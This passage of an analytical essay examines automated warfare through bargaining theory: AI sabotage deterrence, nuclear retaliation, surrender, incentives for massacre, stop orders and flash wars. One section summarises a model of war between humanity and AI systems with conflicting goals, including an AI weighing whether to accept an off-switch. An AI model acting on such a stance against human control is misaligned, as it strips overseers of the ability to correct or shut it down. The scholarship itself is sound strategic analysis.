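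But an attacker has to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 because it needed far less computing power than they expected. American analysts could also overestimate a rival. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it was close to superintelligence. Sabotage could then start a conflict over a threat that did not exist.

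Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce them. Inspections would help a great deal, but rivals have to agree to them first. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to agree, which is possible but unproven. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years.

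Critics also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one that suffers sabotage, so it might as well keep going and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still force the state to spend heavily on protection and might push it towards less alarming methods of research. That would slow a determined state, which is a weaker result than deterring it.

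Protecting AI projects from attack also creates a dilemma. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry resilient enough that attacking it achieves little. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because rivals may take well-defended laboratories as a sign that the state defending them seeks dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became hard to sabotage secretly, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

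Sabotage would probably work better against a lead in software than against one in manufacturing. A state could disable the data centre where a rival was training its next system, but thousands of factories that already build their own replacements would be much harder to stop without a full war.

### War between AI systems and people

The machines discussed so far have been weapons with no aims of their own. Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a war between humanity and AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. He considers systems that can anticipate what people will do and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out much weaker systems because they would pose little danger, and much stronger ones because they would have no need to bargain.

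Goldstein thinks the two sides would find it unusually hard to agree on who would win. Tests of AI systems measure things like the share of questions answered correctly, which nobody can convert into a chance of winning a war. There would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and many people might assume that machines could never resist humans.

The balance of power would also keep changing as the systems improved, perhaps in sudden jumps. Humans would be losing power, which would give them a reason to attack while they could still win, and the AI systems could foresee this. Some bargains would themselves change the balance. For example, an AI system that accepted an off-switch would have to trust people not to use the switch once the system could no longer object.

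Once a war began, it might be hard to limit. Goldstein describes a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. A side that fights a total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side does better with a limited war if it expects the other to fight one, and with a total war if it expects that instead. Human armies have sometimes used obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons, to coordinate on restraint. AI systems might have no territory, cities or civilians, so there would be fewer limits that both sides could recognise.

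Goldstein proposes better measurement of AI capabilities, caps on how fast they improve, and perhaps territory or political representation for AI systems. He explains why peace would be difficult if such systems existed and could act together, but he gives much less reason to believe they will have roughly human-level power for long. If they passed through that stage in a few months, there would be little time for the bargaining he describes.

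### Retaliation after a lost battle

A second-strike force can make attacking a bad choice even for a side that is certain to win on the battlefield. Suppose A's machines are certain to win the whole 100 with losses of 2, but B could respond with a nuclear attack that A counts as a loss of 1,000. Without retaliation, A would get 98, which is 38 more than the settlement worth 60. A 4 percent chance of retaliation adds an expected loss of 40, which is enough to make the settlement better for A.

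Fearon argues in the 2025 volume that AGI is unlikely to change this. He compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, won by size, strength and skill, and war between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A side that is losing on the battlefield can keep bidding. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 percent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A state that grew rich through automation would face the same danger if it invaded.

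B's threat is more believable when A's aims are more extreme. If A wants a border province, it may doubt that B would risk its own cities to keep it. Fearon accepts that a state with better machines might seize marginal territory even from a nuclear power. But if A intends to kill B's population, B has little to lose by firing. Nuclear weapons therefore protect best against the most extreme outcome in the winner-take-all argument, the slaughter of a defeated people.

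But only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A state with a large lead in automated forces could still have a decisive advantage over any country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally willing to risk nuclear war to defend it.

### Could AI find the missiles?

To remove the threat of retaliation, the attacker must either destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before they launch or shoot them down afterwards.

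The hardest part of a disarming attack is finding submarines and truck-mounted missiles and tracking them until a weapon arrives. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe how AI could search large amounts of sensor data for signs of them. Unmanned vessels could also follow submarines. Shulman describes a different approach, missile defence with thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, which would let almost nothing through. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

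Even a very small surviving nuclear force may be more than A can risk. Suppose B has 200 launchers and A can destroy each one with 99 percent reliability. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one launcher survives. At 99.9 percent reliability, the chance is still 18 percent. Reducing it to the 4 percent in the earlier example would require about 99.98 percent reliability against each launcher. Real failures would not be independent, since one flaw in A's plan could spare dozens of launchers and one flaw in B's command system could disable them all. This makes the true odds even harder for A to know.

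This is close to Fearon's main objection. A disarming attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. He doubts that even a very capable AI system could reliably estimate its chances of success. He also draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining the sensor data may be too complex for any computer, and that decoys can make it harder still.

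Fearon lists many ways to respond to better tracking and defences. A state could disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks, or move its missile submarines into large lakes that enemy submarine hunters cannot reach. It could build missiles that change course unpredictably, or hide weapons on the seabed. Russia has been developing a long-range nuclear torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because of American missile defence. A desperate state might smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities. Fearon compares this with drug smuggling, which governments have failed to stop, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

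These responses take time, though. New submarines take years to build, while tracking software could improve in months. A state must also know that it needs to respond, and a rival that had learned to track submarines would have every reason to keep that secret. Fearon's argument is a convincing reason to think no attacker could be confident of success, but a weaker reason to think nobody would try. He thinks a planned attack is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will fire first. Mueller adds that a leader's beliefs matter more than the facts. A government that wrongly believes its missiles are about to become useless may attack while they still work.

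Better automated conventional weapons could also make nuclear war more likely, even if they don't threaten nuclear missiles. Horowitz and his co-authors expect a state that is losing the conventional contest to rely more on nuclear weapons. It might automate parts of its nuclear command system, or put warheads on unmanned craft that could malfunction or be hacked. Either step would raise the risk that a war between machines kills millions of people.

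### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Some people wanted it to use this advantage while it lasted. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. President Harry Truman's government instead offered a plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin despite the American monopoly, and the United States responded by flying in supplies.

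One explanation for this restraint is that the United States had very few bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that it had two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None of those was ready for use, and a crew of 39 needed about two days to assemble one.

Soviet strength in Europe was another obstacle. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. On this estimate, the large American advantage was not decisive, because the attack would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

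Moral objections are harder to separate from military ones. NSC-68, a policy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in April 1950, rejected preventive war on both grounds. It argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet government give in. Leaders can easily condemn an attack they expect to fail, so the paper cannot show how they would have acted if they had expected to win.

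Domestic politics also discouraged a preventive attack. American voters wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later. American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, so leaders who might have wanted to attack before the monopoly ended thought they had more time than they did.

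Events after 1949 suggest that a shortage of bombs was not the only reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. By 1953 it had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's roughly 120, and it still did not attack. But by then the Soviet Union could retaliate against American allies with nuclear weapons as well as with its army. The military explanation therefore remains strong, and one case cannot show how much morality also mattered.

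A shortage of weapons would restrain an automated power only briefly, since a force of 50 machines that doubled every month would number about 200,000 after a year. The rival's ability to hurt something the leader values would be the restraint most likely to still apply, because modern nuclear forces threaten the leader's own cities and not just those of its allies. It would not protect a country without nuclear weapons.

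The moral objections to a preventive nuclear attack would only partly apply to an automated one. The American plans of 1949 meant burning cities full of people, whereas an automated attack might begin by destroying unmanned aircraft, factories and data centres. Leaders who would never order the deaths of millions might find such an attack much easier to approve. They would still have to decide whether to kill people on a large scale if the defeated population refused to submit.

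Of the restraints on preventive attack, public reluctance to fight would probably weaken most. An automated force has no conscripts who want to go home and no families waiting for them. Voters might still object to the expense, the risk of retaliation or the killing of foreigners, but the government would no longer need large numbers of citizens to serve.

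## Refusal, surrender or slaughter after the machines are beaten

Two countries, A and B, fight a war entirely with machines, at sea and over uninhabited land. A destroys every machine B has, and the fighting hurts nobody in B. Under the winner-take-all argument, B's people are now defenceless and must surrender or die. Gartzke thinks they could also refuse A's terms and build more machines.

### Why losing the machines may settle nothing

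Governments often fight because they disagree about who is stronger, or about who will endure more for what is in dispute. Gartzke uses a 1967 episode of *Star Trek* to separate the two questions. Two planets fight a war by computer simulation, and the citizens whom the simulation counts as dead must walk into disintegration booths. The planets could learn which of them has more resolve, because sooner or later one would find the deaths unbearable and give in, but they could not learn which has better weapons, because neither fires any.

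A war between robots has the opposite defect. It shows whose machines are better, but not how much suffering either population would accept. Suppose each side loses 5 by fighting with machines. A government that values a disputed island at 10 might fight if it thought it would probably win, and so might a government that values it at 1,000. The enemy cannot tell them apart by their willingness to fight. If each side lost 200 by fighting, only the government that valued the island at 1,000 would consider it.

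Gartzke accepts that losing machines reveals resolve when the losses are large compared with the stakes. A country that had put a third of its income into its robot army would certainly be hurt by losing it. But states replace soldiers with machines partly to make defeat less painful, so he expects the losses to reveal little about resolve in most serious disputes.

He also doubts that the arrangement in *Star Trek* could last, since a planet would be better off keeping its citizens out of the booths. Similarly, if B lost a robot war, it could do better by fighting some other way, even if it had agreed beforehand to let a battle between machines settle the dispute.

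A can respond to a refusal by offering milder terms, which may be enough if B doesn't care much about the dispute. A can also destroy or seize B's factories to stop B from rearming. If robots run the factories too, A might manage this without killing anyone. But as Gartzke puts it, an enemy "shorn of even its future robots can still say 'no'". If A wants something that B's people care about deeply, A may conclude that it has to hurt them.

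Gartzke cites the bombing of cities in the Second World War as a precedent. Britain and the United States had hoped that precise bombing would spare them the casualties of trench warfare. When their crews could rarely hit military targets, the two countries turned to killing civilians in large numbers.

B has the same incentive to attack civilians, because it can no longer win on the battlefield. In his slides *Democracy and Robots*, Gartzke distinguishes limited from unlimited automated wars. The side with the more successful robots wins a limited war. In an unlimited war, both sides kill civilians, and the side that persuades the other to quit wins. That might be the side with worse robots. Even without an army, B could turn to terrorism. A country that fights with machines may be especially sensitive to deaths, and may have gone to war only because it expected none. The United States left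 Somalia after losing 18 soldiers in Mogadishu.

Gartzke concludes that automated wars will be more frequent but less definitive. Governments will start them more readily because they risk fewer lives. The wars will settle less because the loser can rearm and neither side has learned how much the other will endure. He thinks rivals might end up in almost continuous low-level fighting, with a risk that a skirmish grows into a larger war.

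In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre similarly expects that "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end", and he doesn't believe in bloodless battles between robots. Richard Gatling hoped his rapid-firing gun would let armies use fewer soldiers and lose fewer lives, but machine guns went on to kill enormous numbers of people in the First World War. Scharre also says that weaker countries generally give way when the difference in power is huge, though some fight fiercely anyway.

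Gartzke's conclusion depends heavily on what machines can do on the ground. Aircraft bombed Iraq for weeks in 1991 without persuading Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait. A ground attack then drove his army out without needing his consent. Holding a hostile country has been much harder because it takes so many people, and heavy bombers are, in Gartzke's words, "pretty poor at crowd control". He suggests that cheap ground robots could patrol conquered territory and make occupation attractive again.

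That possibility weakens his prediction of indecisive wars. If A's robots could hold the ports, guard the factories and arrest B's government, A would need B's agreement on far fewer things. B's people could still refuse to work or to change their opinions, but they would find it very hard to build another army. Automated wars might therefore be indecisive while machines are good only at destruction, then become far more decisive once machines can police a city.

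### The reasons for slaughter

The case for expecting A to kill B's people rests on four premises:

1. Killing them carries no military risk.
2. If they live, they might rearm.
3. A does not need them as workers.
4. Machines do the killing, so no soldier can refuse the order.

Only the chance of rearmament gives A a reason to kill. The other premises remove obstacles that might have stopped a victor with a reason. The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), uses Japan to show the difference between being able to kill a population and having a reason to. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and he thought the United States could probably have exterminated its population even without nuclear weapons, through bombing, blockade, invasion and the deliberate spread of disease, but wrote that it "had no reason" to do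 so.

A purely self-interested victor would compare what it would lose by killing the defeated population with what it would lose by letting them live. Suppose A would lose 2 units by guarding B's population, and there is a 1 percent chance of a revolt in which it would lose another 200. Letting them live then means an average loss of 4 units. If A would lose 3 units by killing them, through retaliation, lost trade and outrage at home, it does better to kill them. If their work is also worth 5 units to A, it does better to let them live. A government with any moral objection to massacre would put the loss from killing them far above 3 units.

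Automation lowers the cost of killing B's people and the value of their work. It also lowers the cost of guarding them and the chance of a revolt, which the premises for slaughter leave out. If better patrols halved both the cost of guarding and the chance of a revolt, letting B's people live would cost 2, and A would have no reason to kill them even if their work were worthless.

#### Is killing free of risk?

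Some populations would be helpless. Schelling wrote that against defenceless people, nuclear weapons can do little "that cannot be done with an ice pick". But losing a robot army doesn't make a country helpless. B might still have nuclear weapons, drones hidden in warehouses, agents in A's cities or a way to sabotage A's power supply. As with nuclear retaliation, A would be in the greatest danger when B realised that A meant to kill everyone.

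A massacre would also show other countries what losing to A meant, and they might arm or form alliances in response. This would worry A if it had beaten only one rival, but much less if it could defeat all the others as well.

#### Would the survivors rearm?

Fear of a defeated enemy's recovery is an old motive for massacre. According to Schelling, Genghis Khan early in his career followed a Mongol creed that the defeated could never be friends and had to die for the victor's safety. A modern version of the argument doesn't require killing a population. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, models two states that bargain over two periods and are unsure of each other's capabilities and resolve. The stronger state may choose war to crush its opponent now and avoid making concessions later.

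Gartzke argues that a victor gains less by killing people when military strength comes from factories. He attributes ethnic cleansing and forced migration partly to efforts to weaken enemies whose armies depended on their people. A victor worried about an enemy's automated army would do better to destroy the factories that build it.

Survivors would still know how to design weapons, and some weapons are easy to make. Ukraine built its drone industry from almost nothing during a war, but it had foreign help, open borders and a functioning government. B would have none of these under occupation.

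B's rearmament would be a greater danger if a few hidden machines could build more of themselves. But killing B's people would not stop machines that could do this without human help, and if the machines needed engineers or supplies, A could watch for those instead. A massacre therefore does less to prevent rearmament the more automated B's industry is.

#### What use are the defeated?

Conquerors have often spared people because they needed them to grow food and pay taxes. Gartzke warns that automation reduces people's value as workers and as soldiers. He makes an exception for knowledge work, which he thinks governments must encourage with rewards because they cannot force people to do it well. That exception would no longer hold if AI systems did knowledge work too.

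Even so, an occupier can leave people alone when it has no use for them. B's population could feed itself if A left it enough land and machinery. The danger is greatest if A wants the same land, energy or water B's people need to live, because A would then have to give up some of those resources to keep them alive, and their work would no longer make up for the loss.

The loss of value would also affect A's own citizens. Gartzke thinks the surveillance and robotic police used to suppress a foreign population could also be used at home, which would weaken democracy. A government that no longer depended on its voters, workers or soldiers could ignore much of their outrage at a massacre abroad.

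#### Who could refuse the order?

Schelling believed that even if Americans had a reason to exterminate the Japanese, they would not have continued once the fury of war had passed and they had become executioners. He also thought the victors of the First World War found the idea of killing Germans with bayonets after the armistice repugnant. Machines would not feel this revulsion, and that is the strongest of the four premises.

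Automation would not completely remove the chance that people refuse to take part in a massacre, because people would still have to order the killing, plan it and keep the machines running. Any of them could refuse, leak the plan or sabotage it, but a government would need to find far fewer willing people than if it used human soldiers. Designers could build machines that reject such orders, though a government planning a massacre would be unlikely to ask for them.

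Soldiers have also committed massacres that nobody ordered. Schelling cites the sack of Jerusalem in 1099 as one of many cases in which troops who had suffered through a siege took revenge once inside the walls. Automation would make a planned slaughter easier to carry out, but it would make unordered massacres like these less likely, because robots do not seek revenge.

Speed may matter as much as obedience. Schelling thought Americans might destroy 200 million Russians in a nuclear war, although they would never have killed 80 million Japanese by slower means, because a nuclear war could be over before anyone had time to reflect. A slaughter by machines would leave time for protests, second thoughts or a change of government if it took months, but not if it took a day.

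### Why the living are worth more to a victor

Schelling calls the ability to cause pain "bargaining power". A victor uses it best by holding it in reserve, because the defeated give in to avoid harm still to come. A could threaten to burn B's cities one at a time until B's government gave way, but once B's people were dead, A would have nothing left to threaten. Schelling thought Genghis Khan learned a version of this later in his career, when he began forcing captives to march ahead of his army so that their relatives would hesitate to fight.

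The victor also has a reason to keep people alive, because they can do things for it that force alone cannot. A may want B's officials to reveal hidden weapons, call off saboteurs or keep the water running, and threats can make them do it. If A's machines could search every cellar and run every waterworks, this reason would be weaker.

B's government can foresee all this. Schelling observed that a "clean" war, fought only between armed forces, only postpones violence against civilians until after the fighting. The war decides which side can threaten the other's people, so the loser may give in before any civilians are hurt. The Germans did little damage to Denmark in the Second World War because the threat of violence was enough to make the Danes submit.

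This seems to contradict Gartzke, who expects the loser of a robot war to hold out until people start dying. But Gartzke concedes in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the loser should give in as soon as it understands that its enemy will hurt it badly enough. The disagreement is about whether B will believe the threat. By destroying B's machines, A proves that it can reach B's cities, but not that it is willing to burn them. Automation makes the threat easier to carry out, which should make it more credible, unless B thinks A's leaders or voters would recoil from the killing.

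B may not foresee the war's result, even if it is obvious afterwards. In Debs's model, both countries can be optimistic. The strong country hopes the weak one cannot survive the first battle, and the weak country hopes the strong one lacks resolve. B might enter a robot war expecting to lose its machines but expecting A to give up when B refuses to submit.

### What a beaten side can still bargain with

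In *Strategic Surrender* (1958), the RAND researcher Paul Kecskemeti studied how France, Italy, Germany and Japan surrendered in the Second World War. Amrine's (1958) review, also titled *Strategic Surrender*, quotes his definition of surrender, which is that "winner and loser agree to dispense with a last round of fighting". The loser gives up its remaining ability to fight, so both sides avoid the losses of the final battles.

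As in a bargain to avoid a whole war, the loser can get concessions worth at most what the winner would lose by fighting the final battle. B might keep its courts and local government, or win safe passage for people who want to leave. If A's robots could storm B's cities and A would lose almost nothing, B could get very little, although it would have just as much reason to avoid the fight.

Kecskemeti argued that all four losers had some bargaining power. France kept partial sovereignty in 1940, and its surrender saved Germany the time it would have needed to finish the campaign. After Hitler's death, his successors kept fighting in the east while their troops surrendered readily in the west, which let between two and a half and three million Germans escape the Soviet advance. *Concluding a War*, another review of the book, however, describes the French surrender as total defeat in effect,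 and credits only the eventual Allied victory with saving France from the consequences.

Kecskemeti also considered an attack that destroyed all of a country's significant military power before it could respond. Amrine comments that the victim would have almost no bargaining power and might logically have no will to fight either. B's position is close to this, but the reasoning here leads to the opposite prediction from Gartzke's. A country with nothing left to fight with may surrender at once, on terrible terms, because refusing would only make things worse.

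Japan's surrender does not settle which prediction is better. Gartzke credits the atomic bombs with changing the minds of leaders who had kept preparing to fight while their industry lay in ruins. Kecskemeti thought the bombs caused no significant change in attitudes and that a better surrender policy might have ended the war much earlier. Amrine considered this an overstatement. If Kecskemeti was even partly right, surrender depends on the terms offered as well as the suffering inflicted, and a victor might obtain it without a massacre by explaining what would happen to those who surrendered.

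### Promises to people who cannot fight back

Schelling points out that a threat works only if the victim expects to avoid the pain by complying, since "the prospect of certain death may stun him, but it gives him no choice". B's people must therefore believe that A will kill them if they resist and spare them if they don't.

Surrender creates an assurance problem because B gives up the weapons it could have used to punish A for breaking this promise. Both sides know before B decides that A will then be free to break it. This is a commitment problem in which the surrender itself causes the shift in power. The Armenians of Nagorno-Karabakh faced it in 2023, when Azerbaijan promised them equal rights and almost all of them fled.

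Distrust alone doesn't make resistance sensible, though. Suppose B's people think there is a chance *q* that A will kill them all after they surrender. If they resist, 30 percent of them will die in the fighting, A will win anyway, and the survivors will face the same chance *q*. The expected loss is 100*q* percent of the population if they surrender and 30 + 70*q* percent if they resist. Surrender is better unless slaughter is certain, in which case the two are equally bad.

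If holding out gives B an even chance of rescue by another country, and rescue would remove the danger of a slaughter, B's expected loss from resisting becomes 30 + 35*q* percent. B is then better off resisting if it thinks *q* is above about 46 percent. The assurance problem therefore matters most while B still has some way to change the outcome, such as a hidden weapon, a possible ally or an open border. A victor that wants a quick surrender has to make its promise believable while B still has such options, or wait until they are gone.

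B could try to protect itself by disarming in stages and stopping if A broke its word. Fearon analysed a similar problem in which states bargain over things that affect their future strength. If small transfers change the military odds a great deal, the weaker side makes one concession after another until it has lost nearly everything, but if the odds are less sensitive, the concessions stop at a stable division. If automated war is winner-take-all, small transfers would change the odds enormously, so disarming in stages would be least reliable in the kind of war where B most needed it.

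A's own interests can make its promise more believable. If A expects to fight other countries, it gains from a reputation for sparing people who give in, because the next enemy will then surrender sooner. Schelling retells how the Persians instructed their ambassadors to promise the Ionian cities that they would suffer no harm if they abandoned their allies, and to threaten slavery only if the cities refused. If the Persians had massacred a city that accepted, the others would have had no reason to trust the offer.

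A state that had defeated every rival would gain nothing from a reputation for keeping its promises, so it would have less reason to keep them than a state that had defeated only its first. B's people would then have to depend on A's values, on their usefulness to A or on how little A would lose by leaving them alone.

### Which victor has won?

The fate of B's people depends heavily on A's war aims. The table compares four victors with different aims, assuming that B has no nuclear weapons and no ally able to rescue it.

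| Victor's aim | What it needs from B's people | Would killing them achieve the aim? | Likeliest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change of policy | A government that cooperates | No | A settlement, or refusal and further coercion |
| Land | Obedience or departure | Yes, but expulsion would too | Occupation or expulsion |
| Security | No army and no arms industry | Partly, at a high price | Disarmament under guard |
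| The people gone | Nothing | Yes | Flight or slaughter |

Gartzke's theory fits best when the victor, A, wants a policy changed. A then needs B's continuing cooperation, so killing the population would defeat the purpose. How much A can demand depends on how much B will tolerate. Sechser explains in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that larger demands carry a greater risk of war. Cheap machines could tempt A to make such demands.

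Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be willing to give up 20 or 60. A demand for 20 is certain to succeed. A demand for 60 succeeds half the time, and otherwise A gets nothing and suffers losses in more fighting. If A would lose 30 in that fighting, the larger demand is worth 15 on average, so A asks for 20. If machines cut the loss to 4, the larger demand is worth 28, and A asks for 60 even though B will refuse half the time. A might instead replace B's government, which Gartzke expects cheap occupation to make more attractive.

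A victor that wants land can take it without a signed agreement. Its treatment of the inhabitants depends on whether they add to the land's value. Schelling notes that European monarchs between 1648 and Napoleon's time had little reason to hurt the people of a disputed province, because doing so reduced the value of what they were fighting over. If robots will work the farms and mines, the land is worth as much without its people. The victor might leave them in place under patrol or drive them across the border. The danger of a massacre is greatest on an island or behind closed frontiers, where people the victor wants gone cannot leave.

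A victor that wants security mainly cares about what B could build later. It would probably destroy B's arms factories, keep inspectors or patrol robots in the country, and perhaps imprison leading engineers. Killing the whole population would remove some knowledge, but it would also frighten every other state into arming, which would threaten the victor's security. This victor becomes much more dangerous if it believes that a few survivors could secretly rebuild a decisive force, or if it can no longer afford the inspectors or patrols.

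If the victor, A, wants B's people gone, they can negotiate only their escape. Schelling says coercion requires that the two sides' interests not be completely opposed, and B's people cannot save their lives by making concessions to an enemy whose aim is their death. If A would accept their departure, they may be able to flee. Otherwise surrender gains them nothing, and they have reason to use every weapon they have, including against A's civilians. Automation helps this kind of victor most, since it already has a motive and lacks only willing executioners, whom machines can replace.

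B has to work out which of these victors it is facing, and A may lie. A government planning a massacre would promise mercy just as one that wanted only security would, because disarmed people are easier to kill. B can learn more from what A does while B still has something to hand over than from what A promises. A victor planning a slaughter would lose some of its victims and gain witnesses if it let families leave or admitted foreign observers to the cities, whereas a victor with no plan to kill anyone would give up little, unless it feared that these people would smuggle weapon designs out or arms in.

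## Who can surrender, and whether the machines will stop

To end the fighting, a government that decides to surrender needs someone with the authority to do so, a way to communicate with the enemy, and forces that will obey an order to stop. Germany and Japan had trouble with all three in 1945, even though people directly controlled nearly everything that had to stop.

### How Germany and Japan stopped fighting

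Hitler refused to surrender, so Germany as a whole could not surrender until he killed himself on 30 April 1945 and left the presidency to Admiral Karl Dönitz. The German command in Italy had signed its own surrender the day before. Dönitz sent envoys to the western Allies and authorised General Alfred Jodl by radio to sign for all German forces, and Jodl signed at Reims on 7 May. The Soviet government objected to the arrangements, so Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the high command, signed again in Berlin the following night. Dönitz's government had been useful to the Allies mainly because German troops would still obey it, and about two weeks later they arrested him and his ministers.

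Those orders travelled slowly. Jodl asked at Reims for 48 hours to get word to distant units, although he also wanted time for more troops to escape the Soviet army. Submarines were especially hard to reach because ordinary radio signals don't travel far under water. On 4 May Dönitz ordered them to stop attacking, but one sank an American coal ship off Rhode Island the next day, and another sank two merchant ships off Scotland on 7 May. It is unclear whether either crew had received the order. In Czechoslovakia, many German troops knew about the surrender but kept fighting their way west for several days.

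Japan's leaders agreed by August that they had to end the war, but the six men on its Supreme War Council split evenly over what terms to demand. Emperor Hirohito broke the deadlock, which was very unusual for a Japanese emperor. The government had no direct line to Washington, so it sent its offer through Switzerland and Sweden. On the night of 14 August, officers who opposed the surrender killed the commander of the Imperial Guards division, forged orders in his name and searched the palace for the recording of Hirohito's surrender speech. They did not find it, and Japanese radio broadcast it at noon the next day. Hirohito then sent princes to the armies overseas to confirm that the surrender order was real.

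Some Japanese units fought on after the surrender broadcast of 15 August 1945. The garrison of Hutou, a fortress on the Manchurian border, held out until 26 August. The winning side did not stop at once either. Soviet troops landed on Shumshu, in the Kuril Islands, three days after the broadcast and fought the Japanese garrison for several days. Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda stayed in the hills of a Philippine island until 1974 because he thought the leaflets and messages saying the war was over were enemy tricks. He gave up only when his former commander flew in and cancelled his orders in person. An automated weapon that accepts only verified orders would likewise keep fighting if it never received one telling it to stop.

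### When leaders are dead and links are down

An attacker often tries to kill the enemy's leaders first, but this can remove the only people able to surrender. Hitler's death made peace easier because he was the obstacle. If American bombs had killed Hirohito, Japan might have had nobody who could overrule its generals. American bomber crews had orders to avoid the imperial palace. Iran is an intermediate case. It kept firing after the United States and Israel killed its supreme leader in the opening strikes of the 2026 war, but enough of its government survived to halt the fighting in April.

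A state that fears losing its leaders will prepare its forces to fight without them. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to let a small crew in a bunker launch nuclear missiles if the leaders were dead and nuclear weapons had hit the country. Such a system discourages attacks on the leadership, but it also lets fighting continue when nobody is left to end it. Automated weapons would be easier to prepare in this way, since they need no loyalty or courage to keep fighting.

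Scharre described the "always/never dilemma" of nuclear weapons to 80,000 Hours. The weapons must always work when the president gives a genuine order and never work otherwise, and safeguards against one kind of failure make the other more likely. An order to stop fighting raises the same problem. An enemy who could forge it would win the war in seconds, so engineers would protect it with codes held by a few trusted people. Those people might then die in the first attack.

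Suppose that any two of three officials can order the machines to stop, and each official has an even chance of surviving the first attack. The state has only a 50 percent chance of keeping its ability to surrender. If any two of seven officials can give the order, the chance rises to about 94 percent, but the enemy has more people to bribe or capture. If the enemy has a 2 percent chance of getting each official's code, its chance of getting the two it needs to forge a surrender rises from about 0.1 percent to 0.8 percent. A government might well accept a greater risk of being unable to surrender in order to reduce the risk of a forged surrender.

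Jamming forces a similar choice. If a machine stops whenever it loses contact, the enemy can defeat it with a radio transmitter. If it keeps fighting, its own government may be unable to call it off. The war in Ukraine has already pushed both armies towards machines that keep operating without contact, at least until the end of a mission.

A possible compromise is to give each machine permission to fight that expires unless renewed. It might need a fresh signal every 12 hours and otherwise return to base or switch itself off. The enemy would have to jam a machine for 12 hours to disable it, and a side that surrendered could stop sending the signal, which would halt even the machines it couldn't contact within 12 hours. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) mentions a legal precedent, a 1907 treaty that bans free-floating contact mines unless they become harmless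 after an hour. Small attack drones already have a time limit because their batteries run out. Mines, armed vessels waiting on the seabed, and factories that go on building weapons would be much harder to stop.

Machines that cannot be called off would also make surrender worth less to the victor. A government that has lost contact with its remaining machines cannot spare the victor the final battles, because the victor still has to hunt those machines down. If a machine misses the order to stop and attacks, the victor may take the attack as proof that the surrender was a trick. The loser could hand over its codes and the positions of its machines to show good faith, but that would leave it even more dependent on the victor's promises.

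Sorin Matei, a communication scholar, argues in The Strategy Bridge's *The First (and Only) Law of Robotic Warfare* that the danger is machines obeying too well, not rebelling. Two evenly matched forces told to destroy each other would fight until at most one half-burned machine was left. He compares them to players of tit for tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move. Two such players who begin by attacking will attack each other forever.

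They can escape this if one of them holds fire for two rounds. Its opponent attacks in the first round but copies its restraint in the second, and from then on each copies the other's restraint. Accepting even one unanswered attack may be too much to ask when either force can do enormous damage in a single round. Matei would instead give the machines a kind of fear of their own destruction and have several independent programs share each decision. That would give an automated force something like a human army's breakpoint, but he offers the idea as a thought experiment and expects the technical work to take decades.

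### Flash wars

So far, leaders have had time to decide whether to surrender. Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which automated forces respond to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before people can control it. He takes the idea from flash crashes in financial markets, where programs buy and sell within milliseconds.

The best-known crash happened in New York on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of that in the next twenty. According to American regulators, an investment firm's program was selling a large number of futures contracts at a rate that depended on trading volume and not on price. High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. This raised trading volume, so the program sold even faster. In one 14-second stretch, the traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts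 but added only about 200 to their holdings. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price stopped falling and soon began to recover.

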